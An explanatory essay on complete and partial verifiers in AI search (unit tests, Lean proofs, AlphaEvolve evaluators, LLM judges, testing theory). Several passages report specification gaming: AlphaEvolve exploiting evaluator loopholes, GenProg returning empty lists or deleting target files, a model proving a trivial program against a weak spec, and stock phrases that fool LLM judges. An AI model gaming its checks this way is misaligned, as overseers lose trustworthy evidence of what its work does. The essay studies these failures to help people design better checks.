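# Complete and Partial Verifiers: What Proof Checkers, Test Suites and AlphaEvolve Evaluators Certify

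## How search systems use automatic checks

Many AI systems solve problems by generating many possible answers and using a program called a verifier to reject the bad ones. The verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, such as a piece of code or a mathematical proof, without human review. The proposer, usually a language model or a search procedure built around one, generates the candidates. The system keeps those that pass, either as final answers or as raw material for the next round of proposals.

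A proposer in such a loop can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 1% of its tries, and each try is independent. In 250 tries, it will produce at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. But the few correct solutions will be mixed in with nearly 250 wrong ones, so the system needs a way to pick them out.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on being able to pick out a correct one. They gave a model up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub, and used each project's own tests to recognise a fix. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. They had no such tests for a set of mathematics word problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised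 the share of those problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they chose among the answers by majority vote, or with a second model trained to score them, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. These methods often failed to select a correct answer even though one was nearly always among the attempts. The models in that experiment are now old, but search systems still depend on a good check.

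### Code and unit tests

For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. A unit test runs a small part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an answer that somebody wrote down in advance. The documentation for Python's *unittest*, a testing library that comes with the Python language, defines a test case as a check for a specific response to a particular set of inputs, and a test suite as a collection of test cases. Here is a test for a function called `join`, which should put one list after another:

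```python
def test_join_with_empty():
    result = join([3, 1, 2], [])
    assert result == [3, 1, 2]
```

The machine calls `join` with the list 3, 1, 2 and an empty list, then compares the result with the expected list. The test passes if the two match; otherwise Python raises an error and the test fails. The machine does not analyse the code inside `join` or try any other lists. If a model writes a useless version of `join` that returns its first list and ignores the second, that version still passes. A second test, joining the list 1 to the list 2, would catch the mistake, which is one reason programmers write suites rather than single tests.

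In the loop, a coding model reads a task description and writes code, a script runs the test suite, and the system keeps the code if every test passes. For SWE-bench Lite, the model edits a file in a copy of the project. For CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues also used, the model writes a whole program, and the tests are pairs of inputs and outputs that it cannot see.

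Brown and colleagues cautioned that unit tests treat code as a black box and are less comprehensive than proof checkers. Tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. When they ran the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct for 122 of its problems, some of those solutions failed on 35 of the problems. Sometimes this happened because the problem allowed several correct outputs and the test accepted only one.

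### Proofs and the Lean kernel

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, which means that people can use it to write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A formal statement is a claim in Lean's language, with every symbol defined. A formal proof is a complete argument for that claim in the same language. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* has an example that makes a good partner for the unit test above:

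```lean
theorem list_append_nil {α : Type} (l : List α) : l ++ [] = l := by
  simp
```

Everything before the `:=` is the name and the formal statement. The statement means that for any type of item α and any list l of such items, putting the empty list after l gives back l. The rest is the proof, which is a single instruction, `simp`. This is a tactic, a small program that moves a proof forward. It simplifies the claim using facts from Lean's library, which already contains this one.

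Lean runs the tactic, which builds a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument. Lean then passes the term to its kernel, a small core program that only checks proof terms. The kernel accepts the term only if it is valid under the rules of Lean's logic and proves exactly the statement above it. Acceptance covers every list of every length, even though Lean never tests a particular list as the unit test did.

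It may be hard to picture a proof as a piece of data. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the official tutorial, explains the idea: a statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Take the claim "if P and Q, then Q and P". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of the whole claim is a function that turns any such pair into a proof of "Q and P". Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, write it in one line:

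```lean
fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The function takes the pair and returns it with the parts swapped. Lean checks that the proofs of P and Q are each where the claim requires them. If the function returned the pair unswapped, the types would not match and Lean would reject the term. Proofs of serious theorems are far longer, but Lean checks them in the same way.

The division of labour between tactics and kernel matters for AI because it means nobody has to trust a neural network that writes tactics. Tactics can be large, complicated and buggy, but according to the Lean reference manual, their bugs do not threaten the soundness of the system, because every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel then checks. The same holds when a neural network writes the tactics.

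AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues built, uses this at every step. Its network takes the current state of a proof (the facts available so far and the remaining goals) and proposes tactics, which Lean then tries. Invalid tactics are discarded, valid ones lead to new states, and a tree search chooses which state to work on next. When the search finds a complete proof, the system checks it again from scratch by running the ordinary Lean program on a file containing the original statement and the proof. A further command confirms that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

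AlphaProof also uses Lean's results to train its network. A language model translated about 1 million mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Of these attempts, only the proofs and disproofs that Lean verified went into the training data. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the trained system proved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of further problem-specific training on each. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so another model guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

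Human experts wrote the formal statements for the contest problems. This was sensible, because the automatic translator produced a correct formal statement on its first attempt for 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems. A bad translation does little harm in training, since it still gives the network something to prove or disprove, but in a contest even a correct proof earns no points if it proves the wrong statement.

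### Evolved programs and evaluators

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, works on problems where some answers are better than others. The *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement lists, among other uses, a data-centre scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function, or evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with some other programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. A language model responds with edits, the system applies them to the parent to make a child program, and the evaluator runs the child. The child then goes into the database with its scores. Over many rounds, high-scoring programs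 supply most of the material for new ones.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a problem that suits this method. The task is to connect pairs of 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. An evaluator runs the candidate program to get a network, looks for forbidden shapes, and counts the lines. It therefore checks whether the network is legal, as a verifier would, and also ranks legal networks by their number of lines.

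Evaluators for software are usually more elaborate. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends checking first that the code is well formed and safe to run, then running unit and functional tests, and then measuring performance, such as speed. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises giving partial credit on tests, such as a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four out of five, because a nearly correct program is useful in the next round. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on speeding up computation with encrypted data, describes a stricter rule, under which only top-ranked correct programs return to the database. Under the looser rule, a program's survival shows only that it was promising, so someone still has to confirm that the final program passes every test.

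Users also describe the problem in ordinary language in the model's prompt. This description can help the model a lot, but the search selects programs by their scores, so the selected programs may not meet requirements that the user leaves out of the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it toward valid solutions.

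### When the check becomes the target

The intended property is what the people running a search want to be true of the candidates they keep. To automate the check, they have to write that property in a form a machine can use, as tests, a formal statement or an evaluation function. This written version is the specification. The two can differ, and a search is good at finding candidates that meet the specification but lack the intended property.

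Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimize it. For example, a call centre might judge its staff by the average length of their calls. At first, short calls may be a sign of efficient help. Once bonuses depend on the average, staff start to rush callers off the line, and the average falls while the callers' problems remain. Specification gaming is satisfying a specification or test as written without achieving its purpose, as an employee does by hanging up after two minutes whatever the caller needs.

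Automated search tries so many candidates that it may quickly find gaps in a specification that a human user would never stumble on. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that are themselves search procedures, and one such program may try millions of constructions within its time limit. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was evaluators that tested only a discrete version of a condition that should hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator that checks whether a function is negative only at the points on a grid can miss negative values between them.

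A proof checker closes that gap, since a proved theorem about all points holds at every one of them. But somebody still has to choose the theorem. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guide points out how easy it is to write down a complicated claim, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something that has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

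The faulty `join` shows the same problem on a small scale. It passed its unit test because the test tried only one case. Someone could rewrite the function in Lean and prove that joining any list l with an empty second list gives back l. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the function returns l whatever the second list contains. The theorem would hold for infinitely many lists and still not rule out this useless function, because it doesn't specify the result when the second list is nonempty.

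Some verifiers guarantee the whole property in question, while others test only conditions that a correct candidate must meet. Both report success in the same way, so knowing that a candidate passed is not enough to conclude that it has the property.

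## What makes a verifier complete or partial

Of all the candidates a proposer could produce for a task, let G be the set with the intended property and A the set the verifier accepts. A candidate in A but not in G is a false accept, and one in G but not in A is a false reject.

A verifier is complete if every candidate it accepts is good, meaning that A lies inside G. It may still reject some good candidates. A verifier is partial if it accepts every good candidate and also some bad ones, meaning that G lies inside A and A is larger than G. It tests only conditions that every good candidate must meet, but some bad candidates meet them too.

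Whether a verifier is complete or partial doesn't determine how useful it is. A program that rejects everything is a complete verifier, because an empty A lies inside any G. A verifier whose A and G are equal makes no errors and is also complete.

Many real verifiers are mixed, with errors of both kinds. A test suite can pass a program whose bug no test reaches and also fail a correct program, as Brown and colleagues found with CodeContests. Some designers choose to allow both kinds of error. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby describe ESC/Java2, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs, as a compromise between missed errors, false alarms, running time and the effort of building it. Only false accepts affect what an acceptance proves, so in that respect a mixed verifier counts as partial.

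A search can make up for false rejects by running longer, but not for false accepts. Suppose a proposer is right on 1% of its tries. If a complete verifier rejects half of the correct candidates, the search needs twice as many tries, but everything it keeps is still correct. Now suppose a partial verifier accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 tries, it accepts about 100 correct candidates and 99 wrong ones. A longer search would accept more of both in about the same ratio.

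Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) base their argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* on this difference. They call a verifier without false accepts an "oracle" and contrast it with "imperfect" verifiers such as unit tests and language-model judges. More sampling makes up for an oracle's false rejects, unless the oracle rejects every correct solution. In their survey of 20 papers, all eight oracles were proof checkers.

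### Checking a sorting function

Suppose a search has to produce a function that puts any list of whole numbers into increasing order. A simple verifier runs three sample tests, on the list 3, 1, 2, the list 2, 2, 1 and the empty list, and compares each result with the right answer. This function passes:

```python
def sort(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3], (2, 2, 1): [1, 2, 2], (): []}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), xs)
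```

A lookup table can pass a sorting function's three tests by storing the three expected answers. It returns any other list unchanged, so 5, 4 comes back as 5, 4. Every correct sorting function passes the tests, but so does this incorrect one, which makes the test suite a partial verifier.

Instead of listing answers, the verifier could check a condition that makes sense for any input: the output is in order, meaning that no number comes before a smaller one. The lookup table fails this check as soon as the verifier tries 5, 4. But another useless function passes:

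```python
def sort(xs):
    return []
```

A sorting function that always returns an empty list can be proved to return ordered output for every possible input, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The first sample test would still reject it.

An automated search once found this solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a trial of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding new patches from those that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

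The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing the same number of times in both. The empty list is not a rearrangement of 5, 4, so the useless function fails. Together the two conditions leave only one possible output for each input, because the rearrangement condition fixes which numbers appear and the order condition fixes their positions. *A Programmer-Centric Approach to Program Verification in ATS* (2012) states that a sorted version of a list is an ordered rearrangement of it, and that any ordered rearrangement is a sorted version.

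The condition that excludes the empty list, that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, can also be the harder one to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports on groups of students who had to verify two sorting algorithms. Every group except those with self-contradictory specifications could prove that the output was sorted. The students had the most trouble proving that it was a rearrangement of the input.

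### Three meanings of "complete"

Logicians call a proof system sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A complete verifier, with A inside G, is therefore sound in this sense.

The theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover that may be dishonest, uses "completeness" and "soundness" much as logic does. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applies the terms to language models solving school mathematics problems. In that paper, completeness requires that a helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, while soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any adversarial prover of the same model class. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) likewise measures soundness by false accepts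 and completeness by false rejects.

Research on neural networks gives "complete" another meaning. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given image. The verifier may return yes, no or unknown. In *E-Globe* (2026), a complete verifier always either certifies the property or finds a counterexample, while an incomplete one leaves some cases undecided. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the common incomplete methods compute cautious bounds on the network's outputs and return "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to confirm the property. They never confirm a property that fails, so these "incomplete" verifiers are complete under the set definition.

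*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound. The search is always right when the property holds, because no counterexample exists, but when the property fails it may miss every counterexample and wrongly answer "true". A test suite behaves the same way, so it is complete in this sense but partial under the set definition.

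| Usage | What "complete" requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Set definition (A inside G) | Every accepted candidate has the property | False accepts |
| Logic and interactive proofs | Correct claims can gain acceptance | False rejects |
| Neural-network verification | Every case gets a definite answer | "Unknown" |

The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* uses "positive" to mean a reported bug, so tests have false negatives and provers have false positives. If "positive" means an accepted program, the labels swap. "False accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity.

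### Where a gap can open

People first turn an intention into a specification. A check then establishes some or all of what the specification requires, and a program on a real machine runs the check. Any of these steps can let a wrong candidate through, even if the others are faultless.

The order-only check for sorting went wrong between intention and specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, found a subtler case in Lean. Their benchmark tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs that the programs meet formal specifications. One task was supposed to ask for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Besides requiring the result to be in order, its specification had this condition:

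```lean
∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1
```

In words, a number x is in the result exactly when it is in the input list l and occurs once in the result. "Exactly when" combines two requirements. The first is that every number in the result comes from the input and occurs only once. The second is that any number that is in the input and occurs once in the result is in the result, which is true of every result. No number from the input has to appear, so the result can be any list of distinct numbers from the input, in any order, including the empty list.

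A verifier is complete or partial only with respect to a particular property. In one case, a language model wrote a program that returned the empty list for every input and proved that it met the specification. Lean correctly accepted the proof. Lean is a complete verifier for the specification because every program it accepts meets it. But the program was supposed to sort a list and remove duplicates, and the specification allowed a program that did neither, so the same check is only partial for the intended behavior. A sample test, left in the file as a comment, expected the output 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123 and would have caught the program.

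Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions across three languages and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends reporting each result alongside the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. For the empty-list program, that would mean reporting that it meets the written specification and that the evidence does not support the claim that it sorts.

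A specification can also be so weak that it excludes no programs. Many program specifications have a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the required outputs. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that if no input can satisfy the precondition, or if every output satisfies the postcondition, any program passes. Three of the student groups in the AutoProof study had inconsistent specifications, which similarly made verification succeed without establishing anything.

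Even a correct specification helps only as far as the verifier enforces it. If the verifier checks both sorting conditions, order and rearrangement, but only on the three sample lists, the lookup table passes again. Similarly, testing a function at grid points, as some of Georgiev and colleagues' evaluators did, can miss violations between those points.

The same problem limits checks of the specification itself. *VerusEval* tests a specification on correct input-output pairs, which it should allow, and incorrect ones, which it should exclude. These tests can expose a specification so weak that an empty list satisfies it, but they cover only a sample of the possible pairs. A program may therefore be completely checked against a specification that has been only partially checked.

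The remaining gap is between the check as people describe it and the code that runs it. A verifier's trusted base is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to mean what it is supposed to mean. For a test suite, this includes the script that runs the tests and the files that hold the expected answers. In another GenProg experiment from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted those files, which left nothing to compare, and the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and the others in the population. Comparing output with a target was a sensible check, but the code did not perform it when the target files were missing.

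The candidate's own code can also differ from what the verifier examined. Szász and colleagues show that common verifiers for neural networks prove facts about an idealized network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses rounded numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, so a proof about the idealized network could not reliably establish how the deployed one would behave.

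### Testing every input

A test suite can be complete when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. Suppose the intended property is only that a function sorts lists of up to four digits from 0 to 9. There are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 such lists, and a computer can try them all in a moment. If the verifier checks that each output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, every function it accepts has the property, assuming that the function always gives the same output for the same input.

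In this case the lookup table is no longer a cheat, because a table with 11,111 correct entries sorts every list in the range and so belongs in G. If the users wanted a function that also sorts longer lists, the same suite is partial for what they wanted.

### Freivalds's check

Some checks use randomness. Freivalds' algorithm, for example, tests whether one matrix is the product of two others. Suppose a proposer is given two n × n matrices X and Y, supplies a matrix Z, and claims that XY = Z. The verifier picks a column r of n random 0s and 1s, computes X(Yr) and Zr, and accepts if they are equal. This takes on the order of n² operations, because the verifier only multiplies matrices by single columns, while computing XY by the standard method takes on the order of n³.

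If XY = Z, the two results always agree, so the check never rejects a correct product. If XY ≠ Z, the difference D = XY − Z has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is a sum that includes this nonzero number times rⱼ. With the rest of r held fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so at most one of the two choices makes it zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

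For example, suppose the true product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), and the proposer claims (3, 2) and (7, 5). If r is (1, 0), both sides give (3, 7), so the wrong answer passes. If r is (0, 1), they give (2, 4) and (2, 5), so the verifier rejects it.

Repeating the check k times with independently chosen columns reduces the error probability to at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds (University of Washington, *CSE525* lecture notes; Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for checking language-model computations run by someone else, uses numbers from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the column's entries are chosen at random from the whole field, the error probability of a single round is at most one divided by the field's size.

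The original definition does not quite fit this check, because A changes with each random draw of columns. For any one draw, A contains every correct product and some wrong ones, so the verifier looks partial. But each wrong product has at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of being in A. A natural extension is to call a verifier complete up to an error ε if every candidate outside G has at most an ε chance of acceptance. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average error rate, because the bound must hold for each wrong candidate, including the one an opponent would choose.

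A search also creates many chances for the verifier to accept a wrong product. If the search submits N wrong products and the verifier draws fresh columns for each, the chance that any of them passes k rounds is at most N/2ᵏ. For a million wrong products, this bound is about 95% with 20 rounds, which is too high to be useful, and less than one in a trillion with 60.

The guarantee also depends on when the verifier draws the columns. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), on trustworthy hardware benchmarks, examined a version in which the record included the random seed so that anyone could repeat the check. A dishonest producer could then work out the probe in advance. In a test, a product corrupted by half its size passed because the corruption lay in a direction the known probe could not detect. When the probe depended on the output being checked, the same product failed by a wide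 margin. Publishing the seed therefore made the check partial against anyone who read the record, even though the mathematics of the check was unchanged.

### A language model as judge

A language-model judge reads a candidate and gives a verdict, often without a formal specification. Its verdicts can also be random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts about 86% of the time at a common randomness setting, and different judges agreed 76% of the time. Changing the prompt or the randomness setting also changed the verdicts. So a judge has no fixed set A, only a probability of accepting each candidate, which depends on the judge's setup.

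Freivalds's check has that kind of randomness too, but it limits the chance of accepting any wrong candidate, which a language-model judge does not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejects on a set of mathematics problems. False accepts are often easy to provoke. Single symbols or stock phrases that sound like the start of reasoning raised the average false-accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, though only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Both models date from 2024, but the synthesis also found that larger judges were not reliably safer.

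Repetition does little against errors like these. If a judge accepts a wrong answer in 95% of runs, that answer passes 20 runs in a row about 36% of the time, while a wrong matrix product passes 20 rounds of Freivalds's check less than once in a million. Rerunning the same judge reduces the noise in its verdicts but doesn't correct mistakes it makes consistently.

Training can make a judge harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues alternately trained verifiers and "sneaky" provers, which earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifiers became more robust over successive rounds. But Kirchner and colleagues measured soundness only against a limited set of attacks, and they say that neither models nor people can be perfectly sound or complete in informal domains. *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that a judge may both reject good arguments and miss flawed ones when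 a question approaches the limit of its knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the answers that the paper's judge accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected.

By the set definition, then, a language-model judge is a mixed verifier whose boundary moves, but it can catch mistakes that a proof checker cannot. Bursuc and colleagues used one to compare translated specifications with their originals and find translations that had made the task trivial. A judge that can use the purpose of a sorting function has a good chance of flagging `return []` as wrong, whereas Lean can only check the program against the specification it receives.

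### One scale or several

Verifiers can't all be ranked from weak to strong. In the sorting example, the three sample tests accept the lookup table and reject the empty-list function, while the order condition, tried on enough lists, does the opposite, so neither is stronger than the other. A ranking can work well within one family of checks. For example, adding a test to a suite can shrink A but never enlarge it. *Grading the Graders* (2026) proposes a weak-to-strong ladder for language-model reasoning, with levels from L0 to L5 that depend on what ground truth a verdict rests on.

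False accepts and false rejects also vary separately. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses in a test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Lowering one error rate can raise the other. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people who question a language model about a claim they cannot verify alone. Each added check lowers the upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, but it also lowers the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true one, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If a true claim has a 98% chance of passing each check, it has about a 67% chance of passing 20 independent checks. Freivalds's check avoids this trade-off when the arithmetic is exact, because a correct product passes every round.

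A verifier can be accurate on the questions it receives and still receive the wrong questions. *Grading the Graders* describes a verifier that got 42 out of 42 unit cases right. In use, the language model whose work it was checking broke the problem into the wrong subproblems, and the verifier never received the final answer, so improving its accuracy would not have helped.

Verifiers therefore vary in several ways, and "complete" means only that a verifier never accepts a candidate that lacks the stated property. A complete verifier may still be slow, reject most good candidates or enforce a badly chosen specification. But as long as its trusted base is correct, no search, however long, will find a candidate that it wrongly accepts as having that property.

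## Why one check settles some claims and no number of tests settles others

If 50 points are drawn and some are joined by lines, a program can find out whether any three are all joined to each other, forming a triangle, by checking all 19,600 sets of three points. If it finds no triangle, the drawing has none, because the program has checked every possible set. Another program can test a sorting function on 19,600 lists and find every output correct, but the function may still fail on the next list, because there are infinitely many lists it could be given.

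### Claims of existence and claims about every case

The claim that 625 lines can join 50 points without forming a triangle is a claim of existence, so one example settles it. Splitting the points into two groups of 25 and joining each point to every point in the other group gives 25 × 25 = 625 lines. A program can count the lines and check that none of the 19,600 sets of three points forms a triangle. The drawing is a witness, which is a finite object that settles such a claim once somebody has checked it.

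Now suppose the claim is that nobody can draw 626 lines between 50 points without forming a triangle. This is a universal claim because it covers every possible drawing. There are 2¹²²⁵ ways to join 50 points, far too many to try, so a search that fails to find such a drawing doesn't prove that none exists. Mantel's theorem, from 1907, proves the claim with a short argument. Searches that produce witnesses, including the matrix-multiplication identities that AlphaEvolve looks for, can show that a record is possible but not that it is unbeatable.

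Logicians call simple existence claims Σ₁ (Sigma-1) and simple universal claims Π₁ (Pi-1). *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) defines both using a check R(a, w), which takes a problem a and a candidate w and always returns yes or no after finitely many steps.

- A Σ₁ statement has the form ∃w R(a, w): some candidate passes the check.
- A Π₁ statement has the form ∀w R(a, w): every candidate passes the check.

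The Greek letters come from an older notation that used a sum for "some" and a product for "every". The 1 means the statement has a single block of "some" or "every" ranging over infinitely many possibilities.

The negation of a Π₁ statement is a Σ₁ statement, so one counterexample refutes a universal claim for good. If a function returns 5, 4 when asked to sort 5, 4, it is not a sorting function, whatever else it gets right. But a passed case does not prove the claim. Calude, Jurgensen and Legg (2000), in *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets*, retell an old joke in which someone "proves" that all odd numbers above 1 are prime by checking 3, 5, 7 and 11 and dismissing 9 as a measuring error. A more serious example is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People had confirmed it up to 100 million by 1980 and up to 20 billion by 1994,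 but infinitely many even numbers remained unchecked.

"This function sorts every list" is a Π₂ statement, because it means that for *every* list there is *some* number of steps after which the function finishes with the right answer. A single failure may be impossible to observe, since a run that has not finished after an hour might finish in the next minute. Adding a time limit turns the claim into a Π₁ statement, because each run then ends in a definite pass or fail. Test suites often do this, at the risk of rejecting a correct function that is slow.

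### When a computer can try every input

A function that takes one byte, such as one that reverses the order of the byte's bits, has 256 possible inputs. A computer can test the function on all of them almost instantly, so a test suite can be complete here, as it was for lists of up to four digits.

A function that takes a 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, one machine would need about 585 years to test them all. A large data centre could shorten that, but a function of two such numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a million such machines would need about 10¹⁶ years.

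Dijkstra (1970) made this argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* about a machine at his own university. Its circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers had 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, it would take about seven months, so people can exhaustively test more now than they could then. Dijkstra pointed out that the circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. People need all of them to be right because they don't know in advance which ones they will ask for.

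He concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate the correctness of such a mechanism while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to look at its internal structure. He ended this discussion with his famous remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* treats the remark as a deliberate exaggeration, since exhaustive testing can show that bugs are absent.

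Sampling can still give good reason to trust a component, but Dijkstra noted that this confidence shrinks quickly in a large program. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. For 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

Kang and Kim acknowledge that every real computer has finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and checking every reachable state would amount to a proof. But one kilobyte already allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, so without a shortcut, testing a real system is much like testing an infinite list of cases.

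### What would make a smaller test set enough

Dijkstra's remark leaves open whether a well-chosen sample could do the work of an exhaustive test. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that it could, under two conditions. They considered a criterion, meaning a rule that says which sets of tests count as thorough. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes out their definitions:

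- A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets it allows agree, so that the program passes either all of them or none.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one allowed test set exposes an error.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing one allowed test set proves that the program is correct. Suppose the program passes one but has an error. It must fail some other allowed test set because the criterion is valid. It must then fail all of them because the criterion is reliable, which contradicts the fact that it passed one.

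A criterion can easily have one property without the other. For the lookup table that passed the three sorting tests, the criterion "any one list" is valid because it allows the list 5, 4 as a test set, which exposes the fault. It is not reliable, because it also allows 3, 1, 2, which the lookup table passes. The criterion "only the list 3, 1, 2" is reliable because it allows just one test set, but it is not valid because that test never exposes the fault.

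Many practical criteria concern how much of the code the tests run. Statement coverage, for example, requires the tests to execute every statement. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough. The lookup table is another example. It has two statements and no branches, so a single test achieves full coverage.

Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, report a further difficulty that Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980. For any program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no allowed test set exposes, so the program passes every allowed test set and the criterion is reliable. Whether a criterion has both properties therefore depends on the program under test. For a correct program, every criterion has both,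 because there are no errors to expose. So once a program has passed an allowed test set, proving the criterion both reliable and valid for that program is equivalent to proving the program correct.

### The halting problem and the limits of testing

Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can, in general, read a program and find suitable criteria for choosing a sufficient set of tests. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982), in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, describe this result as confirming how hard complete testing is. The halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, helps to explain why no such algorithm exists.

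The claim that a program stops is Σ₁. Its witness is a number of steps, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps and seeing it stop. Running the program can't confirm the Π₁ claim that it runs forever, however many steps are checked.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops on that input. If one could, somebody could use it to write a program q that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text as input. If p stops, q loops forever, and if p does not stop, q stops. When given its own text, q would then stop exactly if it does not stop, which is impossible.

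People usually credit this theorem to Alan Turing. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), which gives the argument above, examines whether his 1936 paper contains it. According to Kang and Kim, Turing proved the equivalent result that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) also showed that the Entscheidungsproblem has no solution. This was David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of formal logic are provable.

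The theorem also implies that no system of finite certificates that a computer can check could provide a proof of non-halting for every program that runs forever. If such a system existed, we could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible certificates, since eventually either the program would stop or a certificate for it would turn up.
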